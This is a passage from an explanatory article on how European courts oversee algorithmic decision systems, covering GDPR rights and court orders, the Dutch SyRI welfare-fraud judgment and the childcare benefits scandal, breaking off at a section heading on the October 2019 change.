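# National courts as oversight of deployed AI systems: what European judgments have compelled

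## How a complaint about an algorithm reaches a court, and what the court can order

Public bodies and companies across Europe use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which household an inspector visits, what work a delivery rider gets and whether a bank grants a loan. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, compares an algorithm to a recipe in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), because it is a defined series of steps that turns input data into a result. People wrote every rule in some systems, but other systems derived their rules from past cases. Even the designers of those systems may be unable to follow how they reached a given result.

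People who dispute such a result can take the operator to a national court. A judge can order the operator to disclose its files, explain the result, reverse it or stop using the system, and can set a daily penalty for failing to comply. Many of these claims rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that has applied since May 2018. Others rest on human rights, administrative or equality law.

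### Disclosure, explanation and correction

In an invented case, a woman with two children applies to her city for housing benefit. The city's software gives her a risk score of 81 out of 100, a number that ranks people by their estimated likelihood of fraud, error or default. The benefits office refuses every claim with a score above 70, so it sends her a refusal letter, which mentions neither the score nor the software.

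Disclosure means handing over documents, data or code about a system to a claimant, a judge or the public. The city might release the source code, the list of variables with their weights, and any tests it ran before launch. Explanation means giving an understandable account of how the system reached a result about a particular person. The city might tell her that her score was high mainly because its records show four addresses in two years, and that with one address she would have scored 58 and received the money. The statement about one address is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the result would have changed if her data had been different. Correction means reversing the result, compensating for it, or changing or stopping the system that produced it. The city might pay the arrears, delete two addresses that a clerk entered by mistake and run the score again, or abandon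 scoring altogether.

She could win any one of these without the others. Users almost never have the skills to examine an algorithm, as the Défenseur des droits observes, so the code by itself would tell her little. Yet discriminatory effects may show only in the code or in the system's combined results. An explanation therefore helps her, while disclosure mostly helps outside experts, who can test the system on everyone's behalf. A judge who annuls the refusal because the letter gave no reasons corrects her case but learns nothing about the software, which will go on scoring other applicants.

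### Routes to a judge

A person who challenges a public body's use of an algorithm usually does so through judicial review. The administrative court considers only whether the decision was lawful, not whether the judge would have made the same one. In many countries, the person must first object to the public body itself. The deadlines are short, at six weeks in the Netherlands and generally two months in France.

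If a bank or a ride-hailing platform had turned her down, she would bring a civil claim. This often begins with a letter to the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed and is therefore bound by the GDPR's duties. The controller has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. She may sue where the company has an establishment or where she lives. She may also authorise a non-profit association to act for her. Member states can also give such associations standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, without any individual's authorisation. Because this is optional, whether a digital rights group can sue in its own name under the GDPR depends partly on the country.

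A person can bring a freedom-of-information appeal without having been harmed by the algorithm. The Défenseur des droits explains that source code is an administrative document under French law, so anyone may request it from the state, a local authority or a private body with a public-service task. If the request is not satisfied within a month, the requester can turn to the Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents. The Cada's opinions are not binding, so if the administration ignores one, the requester can go to the administrative court. This route can lead to disclosure, except of legally protected secrets, but it does not reverse a refusal that the algorithm contributed to, and it does not apply to ordinary companies.

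The remaining route runs through a regulator. Anyone can complain free of charge to a national data protection authority. Either side can then go to court, the company to contest a fine, or the complainant if the authority has left them without news for three months. This can take years. In 2020 a French human rights league filed a collective complaint against Uber with the French authority, the CNIL, for more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The file went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 the CNIL announced a Dutch fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. Uber appealed, and there was still no final judicial decision in October 2026, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* by the EDPB, the board on which the national authorities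 sit. An appeal can also postpone payment. When Uber announced that it would contest an earlier Dutch fine, Euronews (2024) reported that the appeal suspended the fine until a final decision. In the current case, Uber has already stopped the violations, according to the EDPB.

On any of these routes, a judge who is unsure what EU law means can pause the case and send a question, called a preliminary reference, to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A court of last instance must normally do so unless the answer is already clear. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national judge then finds the facts, applies the interpretation and makes the order. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes an example of this process. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit assessment, that a controller must explain the procedure and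 principles it actually applied. In May 2025 an Austrian court used that ruling to give a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. Only the Austrian order compelled the agency to act, but the Court of Justice's interpretation guides every court in the EU.

### The legal grounds

The GDPR has 99 articles, and a handful of them matter most in disputes about algorithms.

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to tell people, without being asked, what it does with their data. Article 15 gives people the right to ask for this information and for a copy of the data. Under all three, if a decision is solely automated, meaning that it has legal or similarly significant effects and is made without meaningful human involvement, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 16 lets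 people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, which might be enough for the woman with the phantom addresses.

Article 22 allows a controller to make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a decision falls outside the article only if human involvement is more than "a token review", as Rijo recounts. The Court of Justice has since ruled that the article covers some credit scores. Article 79 guarantees a remedy in court against the controller, and Article 82 provides compensation for damage.

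These rights have two gaps that matter for welfare systems. Article 23 allows national legislation to restrict most of them for important public interests, including taxation and social security. And if an official actually weighs the score before refusing a claim, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the duty to explain the logic may no longer apply.

National administrative law can fill the second gap, because public bodies commonly have a duty to give reasons for unfavourable decisions. French law applies this duty to fully and partly automated decisions in two steps. The decision must state that an algorithm contributed to it. On request, the administration must also explain how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and weights applied to that person, and the operations performed. The Défenseur des droits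 adds that a fully automated decision is valid only if the person is informed, so failing to inform them can invalidate it.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these rights only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The Convention is separate from EU law. It binds states, so it applies to private companies only indirectly. Claimants can use Article 8 to challenge the legislation behind a whole system, as they did in the Dutch case that ended SyRI, a welfare fraud scoring system, in 2020.

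Equality law forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A score that penalises people for moving home often might do this if one ethnic group moves more than others. Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the operator must then prove there was none. These facts are usually statistics about many people, which the operator holds, so the claimant may first need the operator to disclose them.

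The EU's AI Act and new product liability rules add further grounds, while the GDPR may change. EU governments settled their negotiating position on amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They next negotiate the text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing articles were still in force at that point. The European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the European Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data rights (reported in Turki, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, 2026).

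### What a judge can order

The names and conditions of court orders vary from country to country, but the main types are recognisable across Europe.

| Order | What it compels | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Production of documents | The operator hands over particular documents, data or code | A legitimate interest, and a description precise enough to identify the material |
| Closed inspection | The operator shows confidential material to a judge or regulator, and the claimant does not see it | A claim that turns on the material; the operator usually raises the need for secrecy |
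| Injunction | The operator does something, such as answer an access request, or stops doing something | A continuing or threatened breach, and urgency if the order is to come before the full hearing |
| Annulment | A public body's decision loses its legal effect | Standing, an appeal within the deadline, and a legal defect in the decision |
| Damages | The operator pays compensation | A breach, actual damage, and a causal link between them |
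| Periodic penalty payment | The operator owes a sum for each day it disobeys another order | A main order to enforce and, in Dutch civil courts, a request for the penalty |

Documents are harder to obtain in continental civil courts than in American ones, because continental procedure has no general equivalent of US discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material on a broad request. A claimant who does not know which documents exist will struggle to describe them in a request.

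When an operator raises the trade-secret defence, arguing that disclosure or explanation would reveal protected business information, the usual compromise is closed inspection. Since the Court of Justice's ruling of February 2025, a controller cannot simply refuse an access request on that ground. It must, as Rijo explains, submit the secrecy claim to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under closed inspection, the claimant's own experts never examine the material, so a judge who may have no technical training has to notice any flaw in it.

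Whether a claimant can get an injunction may depend on the country. A jobseeker sued the German bank Quirin Privatbank after details of failed salary negotiations reached a third party in the same industry, and asked the court to forbid further disclosures. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the EU court ruled in September 2025 that the GDPR itself gives no right to an injunction against future unlawful processing if the person has not asked for their data to be erased, though national law may provide one. Someone who wants an injunction to stop a scoring system from unlawfully processing their data, but doesn't want the data erased, would therefore have to rely on national law.

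The same judgment made damages easier to claim. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that worry and annoyance can count as compensable harm. But the sums can be small. According to Mondaq, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission in January 2025 to pay one person €400 for unlawfully transferring data to the United States. The award was under appeal when Mondaq reported it. Few people would hire a lawyer for €400, and that amount would have little effect on a large operator unless thousands claimed together.

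Annulment costs the claimant less but may not settle the dispute, because the public body often gets the decision back and can refuse again with better reasons. Periodic penalty payments are meant for operators who lose and do nothing. Dutch courts usually set a daily amount and a ceiling, and the money goes to the claimant. The amount matters as much as the order, because a large company can in principle pay up to a low ceiling rather than disclose anything.

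### Courts beside regulators, auditors and evaluators

A judge cannot open a case, so somebody has to notice a wrong, suspect the algorithm and sue in time. With automated decisions, this process often fails early. The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about such decisions because people contest the result and cannot directly see the automated process behind it. The woman in the invented case would probably have argued about her rent and income, and the score might never have come up.

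Unlike a court, a data protection authority can investigate under the GDPR without a complaint. It can demand information, enter premises, inspect equipment, ban processing, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers exceed those of any civil judge. Like a court's judgments, the authority's decisions are binding, but an operator can always challenge them before a court, which can overturn them.

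Auditors and company evaluators can examine an AI system but generally cannot make the company follow their advice. They may understand the system far better than a court will, and they can find faults that no claimant would suspect. The GDPR requires a contractor that processes data for a controller to allow audits by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. An appointed auditor therefore works for the controller, and the people whose data are at stake have no say in the audit. Evaluators, the specialists AI developers engage to test their models, typically see what their agreement with the developer allows.

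Several writers think that debate about AI governance has paid too little attention to courts. Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, argues that the focus on new legislation obscures how courts are "already regulating AI", and supports this with a collection of 500 rulings from 39 countries and jurisdictions. The collection includes decisions by regulators, and its largest category, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession, for instance lawyers who filed precedents that a chatbot had invented. Forty-nine cases concern administrative use of AI. The Regulatory Review's *What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?* (2024) likewise describes the role of American courts as too often overlooked. For Australia, Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, argue on more practical grounds that new regulation faces political resistance, so governance will have to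 rely at least partly on enforcing existing laws.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, disagrees about how far courts can control AI. The evidence comes from American copyright litigation. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the docket had more than 1,300 entries with no trial judgment in sight. Wilf-Townsend argues that such delay also affects the outcome, because companies meanwhile invest so heavily in the disputed practice that a judge will hesitate to declare it unlawful. The paper recommends that lawmakers add administrative rules, third-party auditors and faster procedures, and that judges work faster. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* also warns against leaving AI governance mainly to courts, but concedes that this would be hard to oppose if courts were expert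 and efficient and litigants brought only well-founded suits.

Assunção describes what courts already do, and Wilf-Townsend doubts that they can do it fast enough, so both can be right. It is less clear how far the American evidence applies to Europe. A claimant who wants the reasons behind one credit score asks for much less than a newspaper that challenges how an entire industry trains its models, and a judge can grant the claimant's request without endangering anyone's investments. But narrow cases can also be slow. The credit case reached the Court of Justice in 2022, and the court decided it in February 2025.

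## The Netherlands: a court ends the SyRI welfare fraud scoring system

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), let Dutch public bodies combine their records to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The case against it moved faster than the credit case. The claimants served their summons in March 2018, and the judges ruled on 5 February 2020 without seeing the model that scored people. The ruling is one of the first in which a court invalidated a welfare fraud detection system for breaching the right to privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

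### How SyRI produced a risk report

Dutch agencies had linked their records for years before parliament gave SyRI a legal basis. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, for example, they compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their registered living situation. An act that took effect in January 2014 and a decree of the same year made such linking a standing procedure. The Hague District Court described the steps of that procedure in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

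A project started when two or more public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for them. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and the benefit agencies UWV and SVB could all take part. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance status. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had made the same point in 2014 and warned that linking records could become a "fishing expedition" unless the government named the indicators clearly, according to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2014).

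A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau then merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and ran the result through a risk model. The State told the court that the model consisted of risk indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator earned points, with less likely indicators earning more. In an invented example, if the cut-off was 10, a bank balance that rose sharply within a year earned 6 points and several lock-up garages earned 5, a person would need both to be a potential hit. The government had given parliament both indicators as examples, but the State kept the real point values secret.

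The foundation restored the identities behind the potential hits and passed them to an analysis unit in the labour inspectorate. Staff there decided who was worth investigating, and the Minister sent a risk report on each of those people or companies to the bodies in the project. Police and prosecutors could obtain the reports on request. Each report stayed in a register for up to two years. The Minister announced every project in the gazette. People could ask whether the register held a report about them, but officials did not have to notify them of one. An agency could not penalise anyone based on a report alone and had to investigate first.

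The agencies launched five projects under the new rules, including two in Rotterdam and one each in Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

The people flagged seem to have faced hardly any consequences. Two weeks after the judgment, Tamara van Ark, the responsible State Secretary, told parliament that, as far as could be established, the Capelle reports had led to no investigations (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken*). A draft of the project report gave the number of investigations as zero and explained that SyRI had mostly turned up information the agencies already had. The final version left the number out, and Van Ark could not establish why. The explanation in an earlier answer to parliament was instead that data fields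 had been completed wrongly.

### Did SyRI use machine learning?

Accounts of how SyRI worked differ. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that it built its risk profiles from people already caught committing social security fraud, which would mean it derived its rules from past cases. The Council of State's advisers associated it with deep learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data by itself. The State replied that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree and did not predict anyone's behaviour.

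The court could not check the State's description of SyRI because the State had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators. It accepted as a factual assumption that officials were not using deep learning or data mining at that time, but found that the legislation left them free to introduce either. Because the claimants were challenging the legislation, this finding counted against the State even if its description of the current model was accurate.

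### The claimants and the State's refusal

Five organisations and two writers brought the case. PILP-NJCM's *Dutch state sued for risk profiling of citizens* names the writers as Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The organisations were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the civil rights groups Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First, an association of psychotherapy practices, and the national council that represents benefit claimants. The trade union federation FNV joined on their side.

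The court held that both writers lacked standing because they had shown no concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data, and the mere possibility was not enough. Almost nobody could have shown such a sign, since the law did not require officials to tell people that a project had used their data. The case could proceed because Dutch civil law lets associations sue for the interests they exist to protect, and four of the organisations qualified. The claimants' council did not, because it had no legal personality. In a country where associations cannot sue in this way, a secret scoring system might be safe from challenge because people cannot tell whether it has scored them.

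Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief in support. He saw threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society", as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). According to Privacy First, the brief compared SyRI to an inspector who searches every household in an area, without permission, for signs of fraud. Alston argued that people would immediately resist such a search but did not notice the digital version.

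The State refused to reveal the risk model and its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. That concern is reasonable for some indicators. For example, someone who knew that having several lock-up garages added points to their risk score could register one in a relative's name. But it is a weaker reason for withholding the model from the judges, who were unlikely to pass it on. A closed inspection could have given them evidence to test, but the State provided no objectively verifiable information about what SyRI was. The court called the non-disclosure a deliberate choice.

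### The reasoning under Article 8

The parties agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. In assessing how serious the interference was, the court considered a risk report to have a significant effect on the person named in it, even if no investigation followed. Agencies could use the report for up to 20 months and the police could obtain it, all without the person's knowledge.

The State won on the question of a legitimate aim. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The court accepted that there was a pressing social need to act. The claimants objected that SyRI had produced no results, but the judges did not examine its record because they held that a government need not prove in advance that such an instrument works.

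The State lost because the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between the technology's benefits and private life. The European Court of Human Rights had earlier held that a state claiming a pioneer role in a new technology bears a special responsibility for striking this balance. The Netherlands claimed no such role for SyRI, but the district court held it to the same responsibility. The court also used three principles of EU data protection law to interpret Article 8. Transparency means that people can find out what happens to their data. Purpose limitation means that an agency uses data only for the specified purposes for which it collected them, and data minimisation means that it uses only the data it needs.

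The court gave the most weight to the lack of transparency. The legislation did not reveal which facts could justifiably raise someone's risk, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. A person named in a risk report could therefore hardly contest it. The court saw a risk that SyRI would inadvertently make connections based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. Although it did not find that this had happened, it concluded that nobody could tell without this information whether the safeguards prevented it. The State pointed out that the inspectorate's staff checked potential hits for errors, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

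Without insight into the indicators and the model, or other legal safeguards to compensate for that lack, the court could not conclude that the interference was always proportionate and therefore necessary (paragraph 6.95).

A second line of reasoning, which ends at paragraph 6.106, concerns the quantity of data. Each agency assessed whether a project needed the agency's own records, but no independent body reviewed the linked files as a whole before the Minister approved a project. A national steering group gave the Minister non-binding advice, and its members came from the organisations that pursue fraud. The State had also carried out only one data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people concerned, when it drafted the act. It did not explain why it had not assessed each of the five projects.

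Other claimants can use the first line of reasoning too. An interference with private life is lawful only if it is proportionate. Whether a fraud score is proportionate depends on what it measures, how well it does so and whom it singles out. If nobody outside the government can check these things, nobody can show that the score is proportionate, and the legislation fails the test. The State therefore loses when others lack this information, which seems right, since only the State could have provided it.

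But the argument does not rule out all secret models or all risk scoring. Because the court referred to other safeguards, a secret model might pass if, for example, an independent body examined it before use. The court also weighed its objections together and never held that secrecy alone would have decided the case. It said that risk profiles do not by themselves violate Article 8, and it distinguished earlier Dutch rulings that had approved record linking, because those cases involved limited data and profiles based on objective criteria. An agency that scored people on four known variables and published its validation study would have a good chance of winning a similar case.

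### What the court left open

The claimants also argued that a risk report was a solely automated decision under GDPR Article 22, because removing false positives did not amount to meaningful human involvement. The court found that a risk report had an effect similar in significance to a legal one. It did not decide whether the report was also an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22, or whether an exception applied, because its review under Article 8 of the Convention did not require an answer. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how much human checking takes a score outside Article 22. The court also left open whether SyRI breached other GDPR articles or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to count as a legal basis.

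### The order

The court ruled that Section 65 of the act on the work and income agencies (the SUWI Act) and Chapter 5a of the accompanying decree "have no binding effect" for the four organisations and those whose interests they represent, because these provisions are contrary to Article 8. Privacy First represents all Dutch citizens, so the ruling covered practically everyone. It was still more limited than the order to halt the use of SyRI that Human Rights Watch (2020) reported. The court made the ruling enforceable at once, ordered the State to pay €3,250.51 in legal costs plus interest, and dismissed all other claims.

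The government had to stop running SyRI because it no longer had a legal basis for doing so. The court issued no injunction and set no periodic penalty payment.

Two of the dismissed claims matter for oversight. The claimants asked for the risk models and indicators from Capelle and one other project. The court refused because they could seek disclosure through a separate administrative procedure, and because the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to give them the model. The claimants also asked the State to destroy all the data it had collected and prove it had done so. The court found this request too general, and too closely tied to individual circumstances for a collective action.

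In the terms used earlier, the claimants obtained correction on the largest scale, with no disclosure of the model and no explanation for anyone.

This way of stopping a system has advantages. The claimants did not need the code, experts to analyse it, or a person whom SyRI had wronged. The State could not defeat them through secrecy, as a defendant often can when claimants must prove what a hidden model does. The ruling also removed the legal basis for all the models, whereas a ruling against one flawed model would have left officials free to replace it with another.

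The disadvantage is that the public learned nothing about the indicators, their weights or their accuracy. If the court had found that SyRI penalised immigrants, for instance, every Dutch agency with a similar model would have had a warning, whereas agencies learn from a finding of insufficient transparency that they should publish more. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also consider the judgment's immediate effects limited, because it is confined to the circumstances of the case and settles little about automated fraud detection in general. They add in a summary of their article, IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, that a court might approve a similar system if the government made it more transparent.

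On balance, the secrecy helped the claimants, whose main aim was to have the legislation declared non-binding, but it was much less helpful to anyone who later wanted to know whether the State had actually abandoned the method.

### After the judgment

The government did not appeal, so no higher court has tested the judgment's reasoning. In April 2020 Van Ark explained to parliament, in the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), that the decision not to appeal was made partly because SyRI had not proved effective. No projects were running, and the agencies had not requested a new one for some time. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, which Privacy First attributes to pressure from the lawsuit. So the judgment ended a system that was already dormant and that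 the ministry did not think worth defending. It is harder to say how the State would have reacted to losing a tool it depended on.

Van Ark still wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards. Two years later her successors dropped the idea because the agencies saw no need for one, according to the ministry's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2022). The ministers added that SyRI's data processing had never led to further investigation or enforcement by the participating agencies. This confirmed the claimants' allegation in court that SyRI was ineffective. The ministers also said that all the data had been destroyed when the statutory retention periods ended.

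Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that UWV began reviewing its internal fraud systems in response to the judgment and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of local systems like SyRI.

But the court had left in force Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud without using SyRI, and neighbourhood projects continued on that basis. One ran in Overvecht, a low-income district of Utrecht, from December 2019 to March 2022, according to the city (Gemeente Utrecht, 2022). In December 2022, Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, produced with the Dutch programme Argos, reported that agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods in the same way. It describes lists of risk indicators that included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Legal experts and members of the original coalition told the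 reporters that the government had quietly carried on with a slightly adapted SyRI.

The ministry disputes this. In its *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), it said that SyRI had pooled the agencies' data and searched it for suspicious cases. In the later projects, each agency selected suspicious addresses from its own records, by its own criteria. A municipal project leader listed the addresses that interested at least two agencies, and officials met to discuss them. The ministry called this human work, not an automated process.

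That difference is real, because no central model scored the combined data. But the description covers only what happened after each agency had selected addresses, and an agency could use a risk score to select them. The ministry acknowledged that the childcare and housing allowances service had used such a score to help choose addresses until mid-July 2020, five months after the judgment. According to Lighthouse Reports, this was the algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal. The evidence therefore suggests that SyRI's central scoring ended, but agencies kept profiling residents of the same kind of neighbourhood by other means. It is difficult to establish how similar the indicators were, because the State never had to disclose SyRI's.

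Political pressure and outside reviews eventually ended the neighbourhood approach, which the judgment had not done. In May 2025 the minister announced, in the *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), that the partnership behind the projects was abandoning the approach because there was no longer enough support for it among the partnership's members. The partnership took a new name and turned to themes such as migrant labour. It still relies on Section 64, though the minister promised that no project involving data sharing would start until all the safeguards were in place.

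The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025, gives other partnerships a firmer legal basis for sharing data. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, financial crime, criminal assets, and complex care and safety cases, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The welfare fraud partnership is not among them, so the act does not bring SyRI back. The SyRI-coalitie, which had won the case, nevertheless objected to the bill in a May 2020 letter to the cabinet, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*. Computable reports that the data protection authority also opposed several drafts, and that parliament passed the act only after changes. It adds that people now receive a notification when the partnerships exchange their data. The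 SyRI legislation did not require this, which the court had counted against it.

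## The Netherlands: judges and the childcare benefits scandal

During the SyRI litigation, which challenged a whole system, other Dutch judges were hearing individual parents' appeals against orders to repay childcare benefit. The tax authority's orders often covered several years and sometimes totalled tens of thousands of euros. From 2011 until October 2019, the highest general administrative court accepted the rule behind many of them, under which a parent who could not account for part of a year's childcare costs lost the benefit for the entire year.

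The court is the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State). The Council's separate advisory division had warned about SyRI. Between 2008 and 2020 the judicial division received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 of those cases concerned parents whose entitlement the tax authority had set at zero. The figures come from Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which the judicial division reviewed its own conduct and apologised for it.

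### How the tax authority chose whom to check

Childcare benefit reimburses working parents for part of what they pay a nursery or childminder. The tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, paid advances and checked claims afterwards, though until 2009 it did little checking. Politicians then pushed it to fight fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

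The department selected parents for checks in at least two ways, which accounts of the scandal often conflate. One was a risk classification model that automatically picked out high-risk applications for staff to examine. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that one of the model's indicators used nationality. The model influenced which parents were checked but did not set the amount they had to repay.

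The other was CAF, a team that started in 2013 to look for organised abuse. It investigated parents in groups, such as everyone who used a particular childminding agency. Its eleventh investigation, CAF 11, concerned the clients of an agency in Eindhoven, and the department abruptly stopped the benefit of 232 families. Government auditors found that staff had also requested applicants' nationalities, including second nationalities, in CAF cases. Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, says that the risk of hitting honest parents was knowingly accepted in the group approach, and that these parents then had no chance of escaping it.

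The data protection authority found three violations. The department had kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need. It had used nationality in the risk model although a less intrusive method was available, and in searches for organised fraud without being able to show why this was necessary. The authority judged the last two practices discriminatory as well as unlawful. Its investigators had also planned to examine whether the department took automated decisions in breach of GDPR Article 22, the question that the SyRI judges left open. But the violations the authority reported were based on the general requirements of lawfulness and fairness.

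### Full repayment for a partial shortfall

To qualify, a parent had to have a written childcare contract, pay the provider and cover part of the cost themselves. This personal contribution averaged €1,800 in 2019, or 27 per cent of the eligible costs. The legislation did not specify what should happen if a parent could prove only some of the payments. The tax authority decided that the parent then had no entitlement for that year and had to repay the whole advance.

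In one of the two cases in which the court finally abandoned this rule, the parents had received €15,937 in 2014 and again in 2015. They could not account for €2,174.30 of the 2014 payment and €8,016 of the 2015 payment.

| Year | Received | Not accounted for | Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | Repayment in proportion to the shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174.30 | €15,937 | €2,174.30 |
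| 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | €15,937 | €8,016 |
| Total | €31,874 | €10,190.30 | €31,874 | €10,190.30 |

The strict rule multiplied the debt for 2014 by more than seven and doubled the debt for 2015, when half the money was unaccounted for. Publications about the scandal more often cite a parent who could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands, but the court qualified that example in its review.

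In one of the first cases to reach the court, from 2011, parents could account for only €1,600 out of €60,000. Some parents in these early cases had given their government login to fraudulent agencies, which applied in their names. The judges thought full repayment appropriate where there was fraud or no proof of payment, and they adopted the tax authority's reading of the law in general terms. From late 2012, however, they also applied it to parents who had proved part of their costs, and later to parents who had missed only part of their personal contribution.

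The tax authority argued that if it reclaimed only the unpaid contribution, rather than the whole benefit, parents would lose nothing by not paying, because it seldom caught anyone. That is a reason for some penalty, but it hardly justifies one that grows with the size of the benefit rather than the size of the mistake.

### What reached the judges

The appeals covered many kinds of dispute, including whether a childcare contract was valid and whether the department could stop advances partway through a year. In the largest group, where the tax authority had set the entitlement at zero, the judges had to decide whether a particular parent had met the legal requirements, such as proving the costs. How the department had selected that parent for checking did not affect the answer, so the selection method was not in the file, and judges could not see whether parents without Dutch nationality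 faced more checks than others. More than sixty judges worked on these cases over the years, in a court that handles about 10,000 cases of all kinds annually.

Judges would probably not have learned much by asking the tax authority. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority, which has far stronger investigative powers than a judge hearing an appeal, that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks and held no data on second nationalities. The department's director admitted in April 2019 that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times.

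The judges also knew little about what happened after they ruled. Administrative courts heard disputes about entitlement and repayment, while civil courts heard disputes about debt collection, so no single judge followed a family through the whole process. When judges at the Council of State asked about the consequences, the tax authority's representatives invariably replied that parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments adjusted to their means, after which it would write off the rest. But the authority did not offer this arrangement to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. It also ignored some debts when calculating what parents could afford, so even those with a payment plan could face forced collection.

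Yet some of the pattern was visible. The Rotterdam District Court was already ordering proportionate repayments, and it set out its reasons in a letter that judges from both levels discussed in February 2014. The Council of State never answered the letter, and its rulings did not address the arguments, though it debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some of those involved later said colleagues stressed consistency so strongly that it was hard to question the result in a particular case.

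The judges kept the strict rule but limited its effects. In June 2016 they limited recovery to five years back and barred it for rounding differences. From 2015 they also encouraged parents and the tax authority to settle, which produced about a hundred settlements. A settlement could help one family, but the court did not register these agreements or tell the district courts about them. The cases that troubled judges most could therefore be missing from the record, while the published rulings continued to support the strict rule. The Raad van State concedes that encouraging settlements probably kept it from reaching a more structural solution.

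Parents sometimes won outright, but the effect was limited. In March 2017 the court ruled that the department had acted carelessly and unlawfully when it cut off payments in a CAF 11 case. The parents had lost at both earlier stages, and only a few of the 232 families had persisted that far. An official at the tax authority wrote a memo in response to the ruling, but the accountancy firm PwC later established that the authority had done nothing with the memo.

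### The change of October 2019

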